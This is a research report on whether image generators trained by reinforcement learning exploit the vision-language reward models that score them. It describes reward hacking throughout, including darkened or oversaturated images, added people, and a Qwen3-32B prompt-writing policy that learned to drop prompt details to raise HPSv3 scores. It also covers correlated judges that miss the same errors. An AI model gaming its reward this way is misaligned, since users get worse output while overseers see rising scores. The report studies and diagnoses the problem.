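# Can image generators exploit the vision-language models that score them?

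## What is a vision-language-model reward model, and how is an image generator trained against one?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 first learn from large collections of captioned images. Developers then often tune them by reinforcement learning. The generator produces images, a second model called the reward model scores them, and an update to the generator's weights makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the opinion of people looking at the images, which would cost far too much to collect at every training step. Many recent reward models are vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that take images as well as text as input.

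In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned an image generator against UnifiedReward, a VLM reward model that a partly overlapping team had released earlier that year. The UnifiedReward score rose throughout training, while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The evidence is a reward curve beside a series of sample images. The researchers themselves judged that the images got worse, and their paper goes on to propose a remedy. The run shows that a generator's score can rise while its images get worse, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. That depends on how a VLM produces a score and how training uses it.

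### From CLIP to vision-language models

The older scorers use CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network encodes an image as a vector and the other encodes a text. The closer the two vectors are, the better the text fits the image. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pairs of images, so that closeness reflects preference as well as fit. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this two-encoder design as hard to scale and poor at generalizing to new tasks. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adds that the earlier scorers were trained mostly on images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that CLIP's features are too coarse to capture what users want. A VLM processes the prompt and image together and starts from much broader training.

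To compare backbones, Ma and colleagues trained CLIP and two sizes of Qwen2-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, under the same conditions and counted how often each gave the higher score to the image that people had preferred. On their own test set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 76.9%, the 2-billion-parameter version 66.3%, and CLIP 63.5%. On the three older test sets, the 2-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than CLIP, so a VLM backbone alone does not guarantee a better scorer. These accuracies were measured on fixed pairs of images, not on the output of a generator being trained against the scorer.

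### Five ways to get a reward out of a VLM

A VLM produces text, and reinforcement learning needs a number. HPSv3 gets one by discarding the text output. It passes the VLM's internal features to a small added network, which maps them to a score $r$. Ma and colleagues train the whole model on human choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard model of paired comparison from 1952. If people preferred image $x_h$ to image $x_l$ for the prompt $c$, then

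$$P(x_h \succ x_l \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_h-r_l)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log P(x_h \succ x_l \mid c).$$

Two images with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring image's probability to about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the scale has no fixed zero, and adding ten points to every image's score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of images unlike any in the training pairs, and a generator may well start to produce such images as it trains.

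Annotators disagree, and the plain loss treats every recorded choice as equally certain. HPSv3 therefore outputs two numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability of a preference becomes an average over both distributions:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \iint \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_1-r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2\mid\mu_2,\sigma_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2.$$

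A wide spread pulls the probability towards one half, so a doubtful label does less damage. This gave modest gains of 0.6 percentage points on the HPDv3 test set and 2.2 on PickScore's. The model learns $\sigma$ from doubt about the training pairs, and nothing in the loss makes it increase for kinds of image that the annotators never saw, so it can't be relied on to flag strange images.

UnifiedReward keeps the VLM's text output. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a VLM to write a score when given one image and to write which is better when given two. The training loss is cross-entropy on the answer, the same loss used to train a language model to predict the next token. It doesn't account for a 3 being closer to a 4 than to a 1. For generated images, the target score is an average of ratings from 1 to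 5 by at least three annotators, but the training data combines data sets with different rating scales without converting them to a common range. Only about one training sample in seven is a single score for a generated image. The rest are pairwise choices, videos, and answers to questions about images and videos. In the run with the darkening images, UnifiedReward scored one image at a time.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, break the judgement into 61 yes/no questions about an image, such as whether the details are relatively refined. The reward is a weighted count of the answers:

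$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[A_i=\text{"yes"}].$$

The weights $w_i$ come from a logistic regression on human choices, which amounts to applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the differences between two sets of answers. Unlike with a scalar head, one can see which question changed a score. But the full weight is added to the score as soon as an answer flips to "yes", whatever in the image caused the flip. Using a VLM also did not improve accuracy everywhere. On the HPDv2 test set, VisionReward agreed with people 81.7% of the time, while the CLIP-based HPSv2, fine-tuned on that same data set, agreed 83.3% of the time.

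RewardDance, from ByteDance, turns scoring into a comparison. The VLM receives the prompt $y$, instructions $i$, a reference image $x_1$ and the new image $x_2$, together with the question whether the new image is better. The reward is the probability it assigns to the answer "yes":

$$r_\theta(x_1,x_2,y,i) = P_\theta(\text{"yes"}\mid x_1,x_2,y,i).$$

Before reinforcement learning begins, the generator makes several candidates for the reference, and RewardDance picks the winner by comparing them in pairs. A probability can register differences that a written score of "4" would hide. Wu and colleagues also trained RewardDance on written reasons, but for speed they tune generators with the answer format that puts "yes" or "no" first, so no reasoning precedes the reward. They report that larger versions of RewardDance are harder to exploit, a claim that needs separate examination.

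UnifiedReward-Think writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, built it from UnifiedReward in three stages. They first taught it the format using 5,000 comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had reasoned to the correct verdict. Next they had the model write its own analyses for a larger mix of image and video tasks, and trained it on those that ended in the correct verdict. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the cases it had got wrong, giving one point for following the format and one for the correct verdict. The finished model scores each image on several dimensions, adds up the scores and picks a winner.

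Wang and colleagues argue that a correct verdict indicates that the reasoning is sound, because the verdict follows from the dimension scores. This is weak evidence when there are only two options, since unsound reasoning would pick the right image half the time by chance. Writing out the reasoning also added little accuracy. On GenAI-Bench's image pairs, excluding ties, UnifiedReward scored 70.9%, while the retrained model scored 71.9% when it answered directly and 72.5% when it reasoned first.

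In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues turn pairwise verdicts into a reward for each image. They compare every image in a group with every other, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins.

| Reward model | Backbone | What serves as reward | Training data for judging generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Number from an added scalar head | About 1.5 million preference pairs from HPDv3, HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney users |
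| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision-7B; also Qwen2.5-VL, 3B to 32B | Score or verdict written as text | 32,700 single scores and 36,000 pairs, within about 236,000 samples for all tasks |
| VisionReward | CogVLM2 | Weighted sum of yes/no answers | 48,000 images with 3 million answers; 44,000 pairs for the weights |
| RewardDance | InternVL, 1B to 26B | Probability of "yes" | Comparisons with reasons distilled from ByteDance's SEED-VL 1.5 |
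| UnifiedReward-Think | UnifiedReward | Verdict after written reasoning | About 42,700 pairs, 5,000 of them with GPT-4o's reasoning |

In this report, a reasoning reward model writes an analysis before its score or verdict, as UnifiedReward-Think does, while a score-regressing reward model outputs a number without an analysis. Other papers group reward models differently. Wu and colleagues, for example, call VisionReward "regressive" and UnifiedReward "generative" because they classify models by whether the reward comes from the VLM's own next-token prediction.

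### One training step

Most current work trains the generator with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. The generators are flow-matching models, which start from random noise and move it towards an image in small steps, with a network predicting the direction of each step. Normally only the initial noise is random, but reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare and a probability for each step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by adding noise at every step and correcting the direction so that the added noise doesn't change the distribution of images at each stage. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. This makes the generator a policy in the reinforcement-learning sense, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

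In each training step, the generator produces a group of $G$ images for a prompt $c$. Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps per image during training and 40 when the finished generator is in use, so the reward model scores rougher images than users will get. The reward model gives each finished image one reward $R(x_0^i,c)$ and does not score the unfinished stages. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) points out that standard Flow-GRPO credits every denoising step with the same final reward, whether that step settled the composition or refined a texture.

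The next quantity is the advantage of each image, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R(x_0^i,c)-\mathrm{mean}\left(\{R(x_0^j,c)\}_{j=1}^G\right)}{\mathrm{std}\left(\{R(x_0^j,c)\}_{j=1}^G\right)}.$$

Suppose four images score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes the steps that led to the last image more probable and the steps that led to the first less probable. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, but this does not affect the advantages, because a constant added to all four scores cancels when the mean is subtracted. A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies tiny gaps when the scores are nearly equal.

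For the update itself, let $\rho_t^i$ be the probability of a denoising step under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the image. The generator's weights $\theta$ change so as to increase the average, over the group's $G$ images and the $T$ denoising steps of each, of

$$\min\big\{\rho_t^i\hat{A}^i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}^i\big\}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

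Clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability further once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction. It restrains a single update but doesn't limit how far the generator can move over many updates. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that when each batch of images is used for only one update, the ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

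Throughout training, the KL term penalizes the distance between the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the generator as it was before tuning. For Gaussian steps, it reduces to a scaled squared distance between the directions that the two models predict. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes the penalty as a brake on reward hacking and forgetting. Liu and colleagues report that a well-chosen $\beta$ let them match the reward reached without the penalty while preserving image quality, though training took longer. Their rewards were rules for object counts and positions, a check on rendered text, and PickScore; none was a VLM reward model. The penalty depends only on distance, so equally large changes are penalized equally, whether people would like or dislike them.

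### Samples or gradients

In GRPO the reward model hands the generator one number per image. Another family of methods goes through the reward model itself. Wu and colleagues tune their generators with ReFL, which treats generator and reward model as one long differentiable function and freezes the reward model's weights. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta R = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}R(x_0,c).$$

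The last factor gives the change to each part of the image that would raise the score fastest. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to build adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool a classifier. GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after it appears by chance in at least one image of a group. Gradient-based training should therefore find exploits sooner, including some that random variation would rarely produce, while GRPO should find the broad ones, such as a shift in brightness, so a reward model that has held up under GRPO could still fail under ReFL.

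The form of the reward limits the choice of training method. A scalar head and the probability of "yes" are differentiable. A written score, a count of "yes" answers and a win rate are not differentiable without some workaround, so they suit sampling-based methods. A sampling-based method can also use reward gradients. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes Euphonium, a GRPO variant for video that adds the gradient of a reward model to the direction of each sampling step.

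### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means that the proxy reward rises while the images get worse by the standard it stands in for. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses human judgement as that standard and describes reward hacking as scores increasing while people judge the images to be of lower quality or see undesirable patterns in them. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of diversity. When they trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed, which can't be seen by inspecting a single image. An exploit is one particular way of raising the score like this, and it requires no cunning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to rewards that are imperfect proxies for human judgement. The advantage formula favours images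 that score above their group's average, so if darker images score slightly higher, for whatever reason, each update makes dark images a little more likely.

Overoptimization is training past the point at which a higher proxy reward still means better images. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which proposes a reward model built on a diffusion model instead of a VLM, describes the typical course. Early in training, the proxy reward rises together with a held-out metric that is not used in the training reward. Later, the held-out metric stalls or falls, while the proxy reward levels off or fluctuates. The held-out metric was PickScore, itself a model, so the divergence is only indirect evidence of a gap between the proxy reward and human judgment. Stopping training early can prevent the worst overoptimization, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* objects that this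 doesn't address the cause, and it requires knowing when to stop.

Published results conflict even for a single reward model. When Wang and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO against UnifiedReward, three automatic scores not used as the reward all rose: CLIP from 34.40 to 34.43, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.38, and an aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.31. In the *Pref-GRPO* run, training against the same reward model led to images that the researchers found unnaturally dark. Perhaps the FLUX.1-dev run ended before training began to damage the images, or perhaps the damage occurred and the three scores did not reflect it.

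## How can one tell that a reward model has been exploited?

Nobody can measure the real quality of an image directly, so each claim that a generator has exploited its reward model relies on a substitute. People may inspect the images, use another automatic score or ask a panel of raters, and these methods can disagree.

### Samples and variety

Looking at the images can reveal a defect that no existing metric measures and show where in the generation process damage arises. *GRPO-Guard*, which proposes a change to GRPO's clipping, shows the finished image that an overoptimized generator predicts at successive denoising steps. At the early, noisy steps, the prediction contains little beyond the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. Noise and artifacts remain even at the last steps.

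A few samples don't show how often a defect occurs, and researchers who propose a remedy usually pick the examples themselves. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues evaluated all generators with the same prompts and starting noise. This removes some of the luck from the comparison, but someone still chose which prompts to print.

A drop in the variety of a generator's images may be a real loss to users, but it doesn't prove that the reward model has a flaw. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared the variety of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after tuning with Flow-GRPO on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. By his measure, 32 images for one prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different ones before tuning and 3.1 after. Yet people found that 79.1% of the tuned generator's images matched their prompts,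 against 58.0% before tuning. Variety can also fall without reinforcement learning. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that classifier-free guidance, a sampling setting that pushes an image harder towards its prompt, improved the untuned generator's quality and reduced its diversity.

The spread of rewards within a group is easier to monitor, since GRPO already computes it, and RewardDance treats a wide spread as a sign of resistance to hacking. A narrow spread can mean that the generator now produces only one kind of image, that all the images are good, or that the reward model can't distinguish them. A wide spread can result from the reward formula alone. For example, if each image's reward is its win rate against the rest of its group, eight images ranked without ties always get rewards of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however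 similar they are.

### Held-out metrics and gold scores

A held-out metric gives a number for every checkpoint, and the researcher can't pick the examples that suit the argument. It helps only if it falls when the images get worse. Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev separately on HPSv2 and on UnifiedReward, then scored the results with metrics that neither run had trained on. UniGenBench, in the last column of scores, is their own benchmark of how well images follow prompts.

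| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval | UniGenBench | Researchers' description of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 62.92 | 61.30 | – |
| Tuned on HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 59.31 | 58.77 | Oversaturated |
| Tuned on UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 67.28 | 63.62 | Unnaturally dark |

The three quality metrics rose in both runs. In the HPSv2 run, the table does show a problem, because scores fell on the two prompt-following benchmarks, which measure something other than the training target. In the UnifiedReward run, all five scores rose, so nothing in the table confirms the researchers' judgement that the images got worse.

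Comparing only the first and last scores can also miss a decline. A metric that rises from 6.1 to 6.6 and then falls to 6.3 still ends above its starting value, so detecting overoptimization requires scores from intermediate checkpoints.

A metric left out of the training reward can still share the reward's errors. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, are both built on CLIP and may well overrate the same things. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization* used HPSv2 as a control metric for generators tuned on PickScore and concluded that PickScore training optimizes human preference well. Because the two scorers are so similar, the HPSv2 results are weak evidence of what people prefer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* used a better design, tracking four scores for aesthetics or preference and three for prompt alignment during training. If a generator exploits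 a preference score, its alignment scores may still drop.

GRPO-Guard tuned generators on GenEval, a check of rendered text and PickScore, then measured image quality with a "gold score" that combined HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. None of these three was a training reward, so the test was fair in that narrow sense. But UnifiedReward may itself be exploitable, since its score rose as another generator's images darkened. A method that produces the kind of image UnifiedReward overrates would get an inflated gold score.

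The problem is worse for a generator tuned on UnifiedReward, because the gold score then includes the proxy reward. If UnifiedReward rises by 0.3 on a common scale while the two scores not used in tuning, HPSv2 and ImageReward, each fall by 0.1, the average of the three still rises by about 0.03.

Averaging does reduce errors that the judges make independently. If $n$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

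$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of three judges leaves a third of a single judge's error variance if their errors are independent, but 73% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6. A gold score averaged from several judges is therefore less reliable when their errors are more correlated.

### VLMs as judges of VLM-tuned generators

UniGenBench uses Gemini-2.5-Pro, Google's VLM, to mark images. The benchmark has 600 prompts, each with one to five points that an image either satisfies or doesn't. Gemini also generated the prompts and the points. Wang and colleagues tuned their generators on 5,000 prompts from the same pipeline, none of which are test prompts. The benchmark's points concern content, so an image that is far too dark can satisfy all of them.

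To validate the marking, Wang and colleagues sampled 400 combinations of prompt, image and point, and had five annotators judge each one. Gemini agreed with the majority of annotators 83% of the time. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.66 between Gemini and the majority. Its formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

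where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall shares of "yes" and "no" but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reported figures imply a $p_e$ of 0.5: half the verdicts would have matched by luck, and Gemini covered about two thirds of the remaining distance.

That makes Gemini a usable judge, but clearly a weaker one than a person. The figures are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each of the ten dimensions has 40 items, yet their annotator agreement averages 0.90, not 0.92, and the accuracy of 0.79 given for two of them is impossible with 40 items.

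How much a 17% error rate matters depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a judge passes a share $s$ of the correct images and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A generator whose true success rate is $q$ then receives the score

$$f+(s-f)\,q.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for two generators, the errors shrink the measured difference between them but leave the better one ahead. If $f$ is higher for one generator, the order can reverse. The 400 validation images came from models of varying strength, so overall accuracy can't show whether Gemini is more lenient towards generators tuned on another VLM.

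A second VLM may be too lenient when it judges a generator trained against the first. Training removes the mistakes that the first VLM penalizes and leaves those it overlooks, so a second VLM that overlooks the same mistakes will miss them too. Some VLM reward models are also related to likely judges. UnifiedReward-Think started from UnifiedReward and learned its format from GPT-4o's reasoning, so neither UnifiedReward nor GPT-4o would be an independent judge of a generator tuned on UnifiedReward-Think.

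Bhatnagar measured something close to this. For each of 398 prompts, he had a VLM choose the best of 16 images from the untuned generator, then compared it with one image from the generator tuned on GenEval. People judged whether each image matched its prompt without knowing which model had made it, and several automatic judges did the same for those images.

| Judge | Success rate of VLM-picked images minus tuned generator's, in points | Correct images passed: picked / tuned | Wrong images passed: picked / tuned |
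|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector with colour check | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | −3.8 | 86.4% / 92.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −1.5 | 90.7% / 94.4% | 33.1% / 14.6% |

All three VLM judges passed wrong images far more often when another VLM had picked them. The picker and the Qwen judges use language models from the same family, but Idefics3 comes from a different developer and uses a Llama language model. The larger Qwen model was no stricter with the wrong picks than Idefics3. A second round of labelling, on newly drawn images, showed the same pattern.

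These images were selected by a VLM, not produced by a generator trained against one with reinforcement learning. Both processes favour images that the VLM rates highly, but training can also move the generator towards images it would almost never have made before, so the leniency may not be the same size.

The judge used a different object detector from the training reward but the same kind of colour check. It recognized a larger share of the correct images from the generator tuned with reinforcement learning than of the correct picked images, so its scores showed nearly twice the advantage that people saw. Bhatnagar then replaced the colour classifier with one trained elsewhere. On prompts that mention colours, this gap in recognition shrank from about 23 points to 21 in one round of labelling and to 13 in the other. The judge now shared neither component with the training reward, but it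 judged images in the same way and still favoured the tuned generator.

Studies of language models have found that models from different families share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Its judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises, so a stronger judge may also be less independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automatic graders of text agreed with one another more than with the human labels, even when they came from different vendors.

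For VLMs, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judges tend to favour image captions written by themselves or by related models. It attributes the preference for related models to reused components and overlapping training data. Its remedy, a panel of several models, reduces the biases peculiar to one model, but errors common to the whole panel would remain. All four studies concern text output, so applying their findings to an image generator tuned to score well with a VLM is an inference, though Bhatnagar's results make it a reasonable one.

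### Human raters

Human ratings come closest to what the reward is meant to measure, and they can show differences that benchmarks miss. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) proposes an adversarial reward and reports benchmark scores comparable to Flow-GRPO's. Human raters still preferred its images in 70% of comparisons on image quality in the PickScore experiment and 85.3% on aesthetics in the text-rendering experiment.

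Raters in a human comparison should not know which generator made an image, because they may favour the method they expect to win. They also need to see enough images for a real gap to be detectable. Bhatnagar originally planned a human comparison on only 80 prompts, which gave a gap of 1.3 points with a 95% interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. It took the full set of 398 prompts to establish a gap of about five points. The comparison also covers only what raters are asked to judge. Bhatnagar's labels record whether an image matches its prompt, so they can't rule out a loss of visual quality.

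Human raters can show that a generator got worse during training only if they compare it with an earlier checkpoint of itself or with the generator before tuning. In GRPO-Guard's human study, evaluators instead compared images from two tuned generators, GRPO-Guard and a baseline. They saw 100 pairs for each of two tasks and clearly preferred the quality of GRPO-Guard's images. The researchers conclude that the baseline was severely overoptimized, but this preference doesn't show that either generator got worse during training.

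A convincing case of reward hacking needs a proxy reward that rises during a training run while an independent measure falls. That measure should be of a different type from the reward, not just a similar one with another name. The best is a panel of blinded raters who compare images from earlier and later checkpoints on the same prompts. The darkening of images trained with UnifiedReward meets only part of this standard, because no outside metric fell and no blinded panel has confirmed that the images got worse.

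## What exploits have generators found in these reward models?

### UnifiedReward: darker images and better scores

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward using Flow-GRPO with eight images per prompt. The generator's images darkened during training, and the darkening is also visible in a side-by-side comparison with other tuned generators. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the way GRPO normalizes nearly equal scores, which would make the optimizer as much at fault as UnifiedReward.

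Yet the automatic scores rose for both image quality and prompt following. The tuned generator improved in all ten dimensions of UniGenBench, and its score on T2I-CompBench, another test of prompt following, rose from 48.17 to 50.20. The T2I-CompBench sub-score for 3D positions did not change, and no score fell.

The scores may come from an early checkpoint, before the images had darkened much. Wang and colleagues give the learning rate, the number of GPUs and the number of images per prompt, but not the length of the run, and their tables don't identify the checkpoint. The UnifiedReward scores are consistent with an early checkpoint. The generator trained to maximize that score rose only from 3.04 to 3.14 with tuning. Two other generators, trained on win rates instead of raw scores, reached 3.20 and 3.26, and the researchers report that their images darkened less. If the first generator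 had been well into exploiting UnifiedReward at that checkpoint, it should have had the highest UnifiedReward score of the three, but it had the lowest.

Another possibility is that the metrics don't measure darkness. The run on the CLIP-based HPSv2 partly tests this, because its images became heavily oversaturated from about step 160. Its UniGenBench style score fell from 83.90 to 75.20, whereas the score rose to 86.10 after training on UnifiedReward. Gemini's style scores can therefore fall when training on a reward model damages the look of the images. But they may still miss excessive darkness, because an image can be much too dark and still match a requested style such as watercolour.

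Both explanations could be true. Measuring average pixel brightness at each checkpoint would help a lot in telling them apart, and it would take very little computation. Until someone does that, the run supports only the claim that training on UnifiedReward pushed this generator towards a look that the researchers found unnatural, and that at some point in the same training it had become somewhat better at following prompts. It is unknown whether people would accept the unnatural look in exchange for better prompt following.

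UnifiedReward's scores fall when a generator exploits some other reward. *GDRO* (2026) describes generators tuned with Flow-GRPO on a text-rendering reward, which is high when a character-recognition program can read the requested words. The generators learned to let the lettering dominate the image, which earned full marks but lost most of the other detail. As this happened, UnifiedReward's scores for alignment, coherence and style fell reliably enough for *GDRO* to build a corrected score from them, though it warns that they track the exploit only roughly. UnifiedReward can therefore help detect exploits in runs that don't train on it, but this isn't evidence that it would detect exploits learned by training on its own score.

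### HPSv3: added people and ignored instructions

Three groups have reported exploits of HPSv3, and each optimized for its score in a different way. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO for up to 500 steps, with a KL penalty throughout. Each step used 48 prompts and 24 images per prompt, or about 576,000 images over 500 steps. One prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps the generator also added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Kao and colleagues observe that reward models of this kind overrate bright light, strong contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people.

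They measured prompt following on TIIF and on UniGenBench++, an extended version of UniGenBench, each with short and long prompts. TIIF's overall score is a plain average of nine categories, including text rendering, so the table also gives the average of the other eight.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Before tuning | Tuned on HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 58.8 |
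| Style category only | 87.6 | 81.2 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Style category only | 91.7 | 82.7 |
| TIIF, short prompts | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Without text rendering | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| TIIF, long prompts | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Without text rendering | 66.7 | 66.0 |

Much of the apparent conflict between the two benchmarks comes from text rendering, where the TIIF score rose from 45.7 to 62.0 on short prompts and from 30.3 to 50.7 on long ones. Without that category, the TIIF gain on short prompts shrinks by almost half and the gain on long prompts becomes a small loss. The generator seems to have become better at writing words in its images but, on balance, no better at the rest. The overall losses on UniGenBench++ are small and come without error margins. The fall in the style score is more convincing because it is large and appears with both short and long prompts.

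These scores don't measure the added people, because an image that contains the hat, the snowball and a stranger can pass every check on the hat and the snowball. The evidence for the stranger is an illustrated example, and nobody has counted how often this happens. The scores may also come from a different checkpoint than the picture, because Kao and colleagues report results from between steps 100 and 500. In their human study, 30 annotators picked the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and chose the one from the researchers' own method 44.8% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the annotators found a generator tuned on a conventional reward model worse than the untuned one.

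Unrequested people also appear when the reward model isn't a VLM. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* shows them at step 780 of a run with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, apparently trained against the paper's own diffusion-based reward model. The same run drifted towards animation. If two reward models with such different backbones lead to the same exploit, the cause may be their shared training on human preferences. A plausible but untested explanation is that people more often choose pictures with people in them.

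In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, Lim and Gandelsman (2026) used GRPO to train a language model, Qwen3-32B, to choose settings for FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights stayed frozen. One version wrote the generator's prompt and could change the wording during denoising. Other versions each controlled either the negative prompt (a list of things to avoid), the guidance scale or the noise schedule. After 1,000 steps of training on HPSv3, they found severe reward hacking, although they had expected a frozen generator to limit it because it can't drift far from the images it normally makes.

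The table compares images made with the learned settings against images made with the default ones. The first figure in each cell is the win rate by HPSv3's score. The second is the win rate according to Gemini 3 Flash, which judged both prompt adherence and looks.

| Setting learned from HPSv3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5: HPSv3 / Gemini | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv3 / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 65.4% / 37.7% | 67.5% / 12.5% |
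| Negative prompt | 73.8% / 57.3% | 42.5% / 65.8% |
| Guidance scale | 63.3% / 42.3% | 65.0% / 47.4% |
| Noise schedule | 47.9% / 52.7% | 65.8% / 57.9% |

HPSv3's win rate rose above one half in six of the eight cases, and in four of those six Gemini preferred the default settings, though one of the four was nearly even. The gap between HPSv3 and Gemini is widest where the language model writes the prompt. A plausible reason is that a policy that controls the wording can leave out a detail that would make the picture less attractive, which a policy that controls only the noise schedule cannot do. Lim and Gandelsman report that the policy learned to ignore small but important details in favour of looks.

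They also show the weakness in HPSv3 directly. For a prompt that specified black-and-white film, HPSv3 scored a colour image 10.953 and a black-and-white one 9.276. If these are read as plain Bradley-Terry scores, HPSv3 predicts that a person would choose the colour image about 84% of the time.

When the same system learned to write prompts for FLUX.1-dev from Gemini's verdicts instead of HPSv3's, its images won 60.3% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 57.5% of those judged by HPSv3. The disagreement between the two judges therefore comes from training on HPSv3, not from the rest of the set-up.

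But disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong. In the opposite direction, a negative-prompt policy trained on Gemini's verdicts for FLUX.1-dev had a win rate of 62.3% under Gemini and only 35.0% under HPSv3. By the logic of the first case, that would count as an exploit of Gemini. It could equally be a quirk of HPSv3, since the negative-prompt policy trained on HPSv3 also lost by HPSv3's score and won by Gemini's. Only human judgements could settle this, but the user study compared the default settings with a different policy, which writes prompts and was trained on Gemini's verdicts. On ordinary requests to Stable Diffusion 3.5, people preferred that policy's images 55.8% of the time, while Gemini preferred them 60.1% of the time. With 511 human judgements spread over four comparisons, the difference may be chance.

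Training on HPSv3's gradients is a third route to an exploit. *FAIL* (2026), which proposes training a generator to imitate expert images, includes for comparison a generator optimized only on HPSv3's gradient. Its images became oversaturated and developed spurious fine texture (high-frequency artifacts). This loosely fits the expectation that gradient-based training uncovers exploits that GRPO misses. However, the evidence is limited to sample images from a paper proposing an alternative method, and without a GRPO run on the same generator, we can't tell whether the gradients caused the texture.

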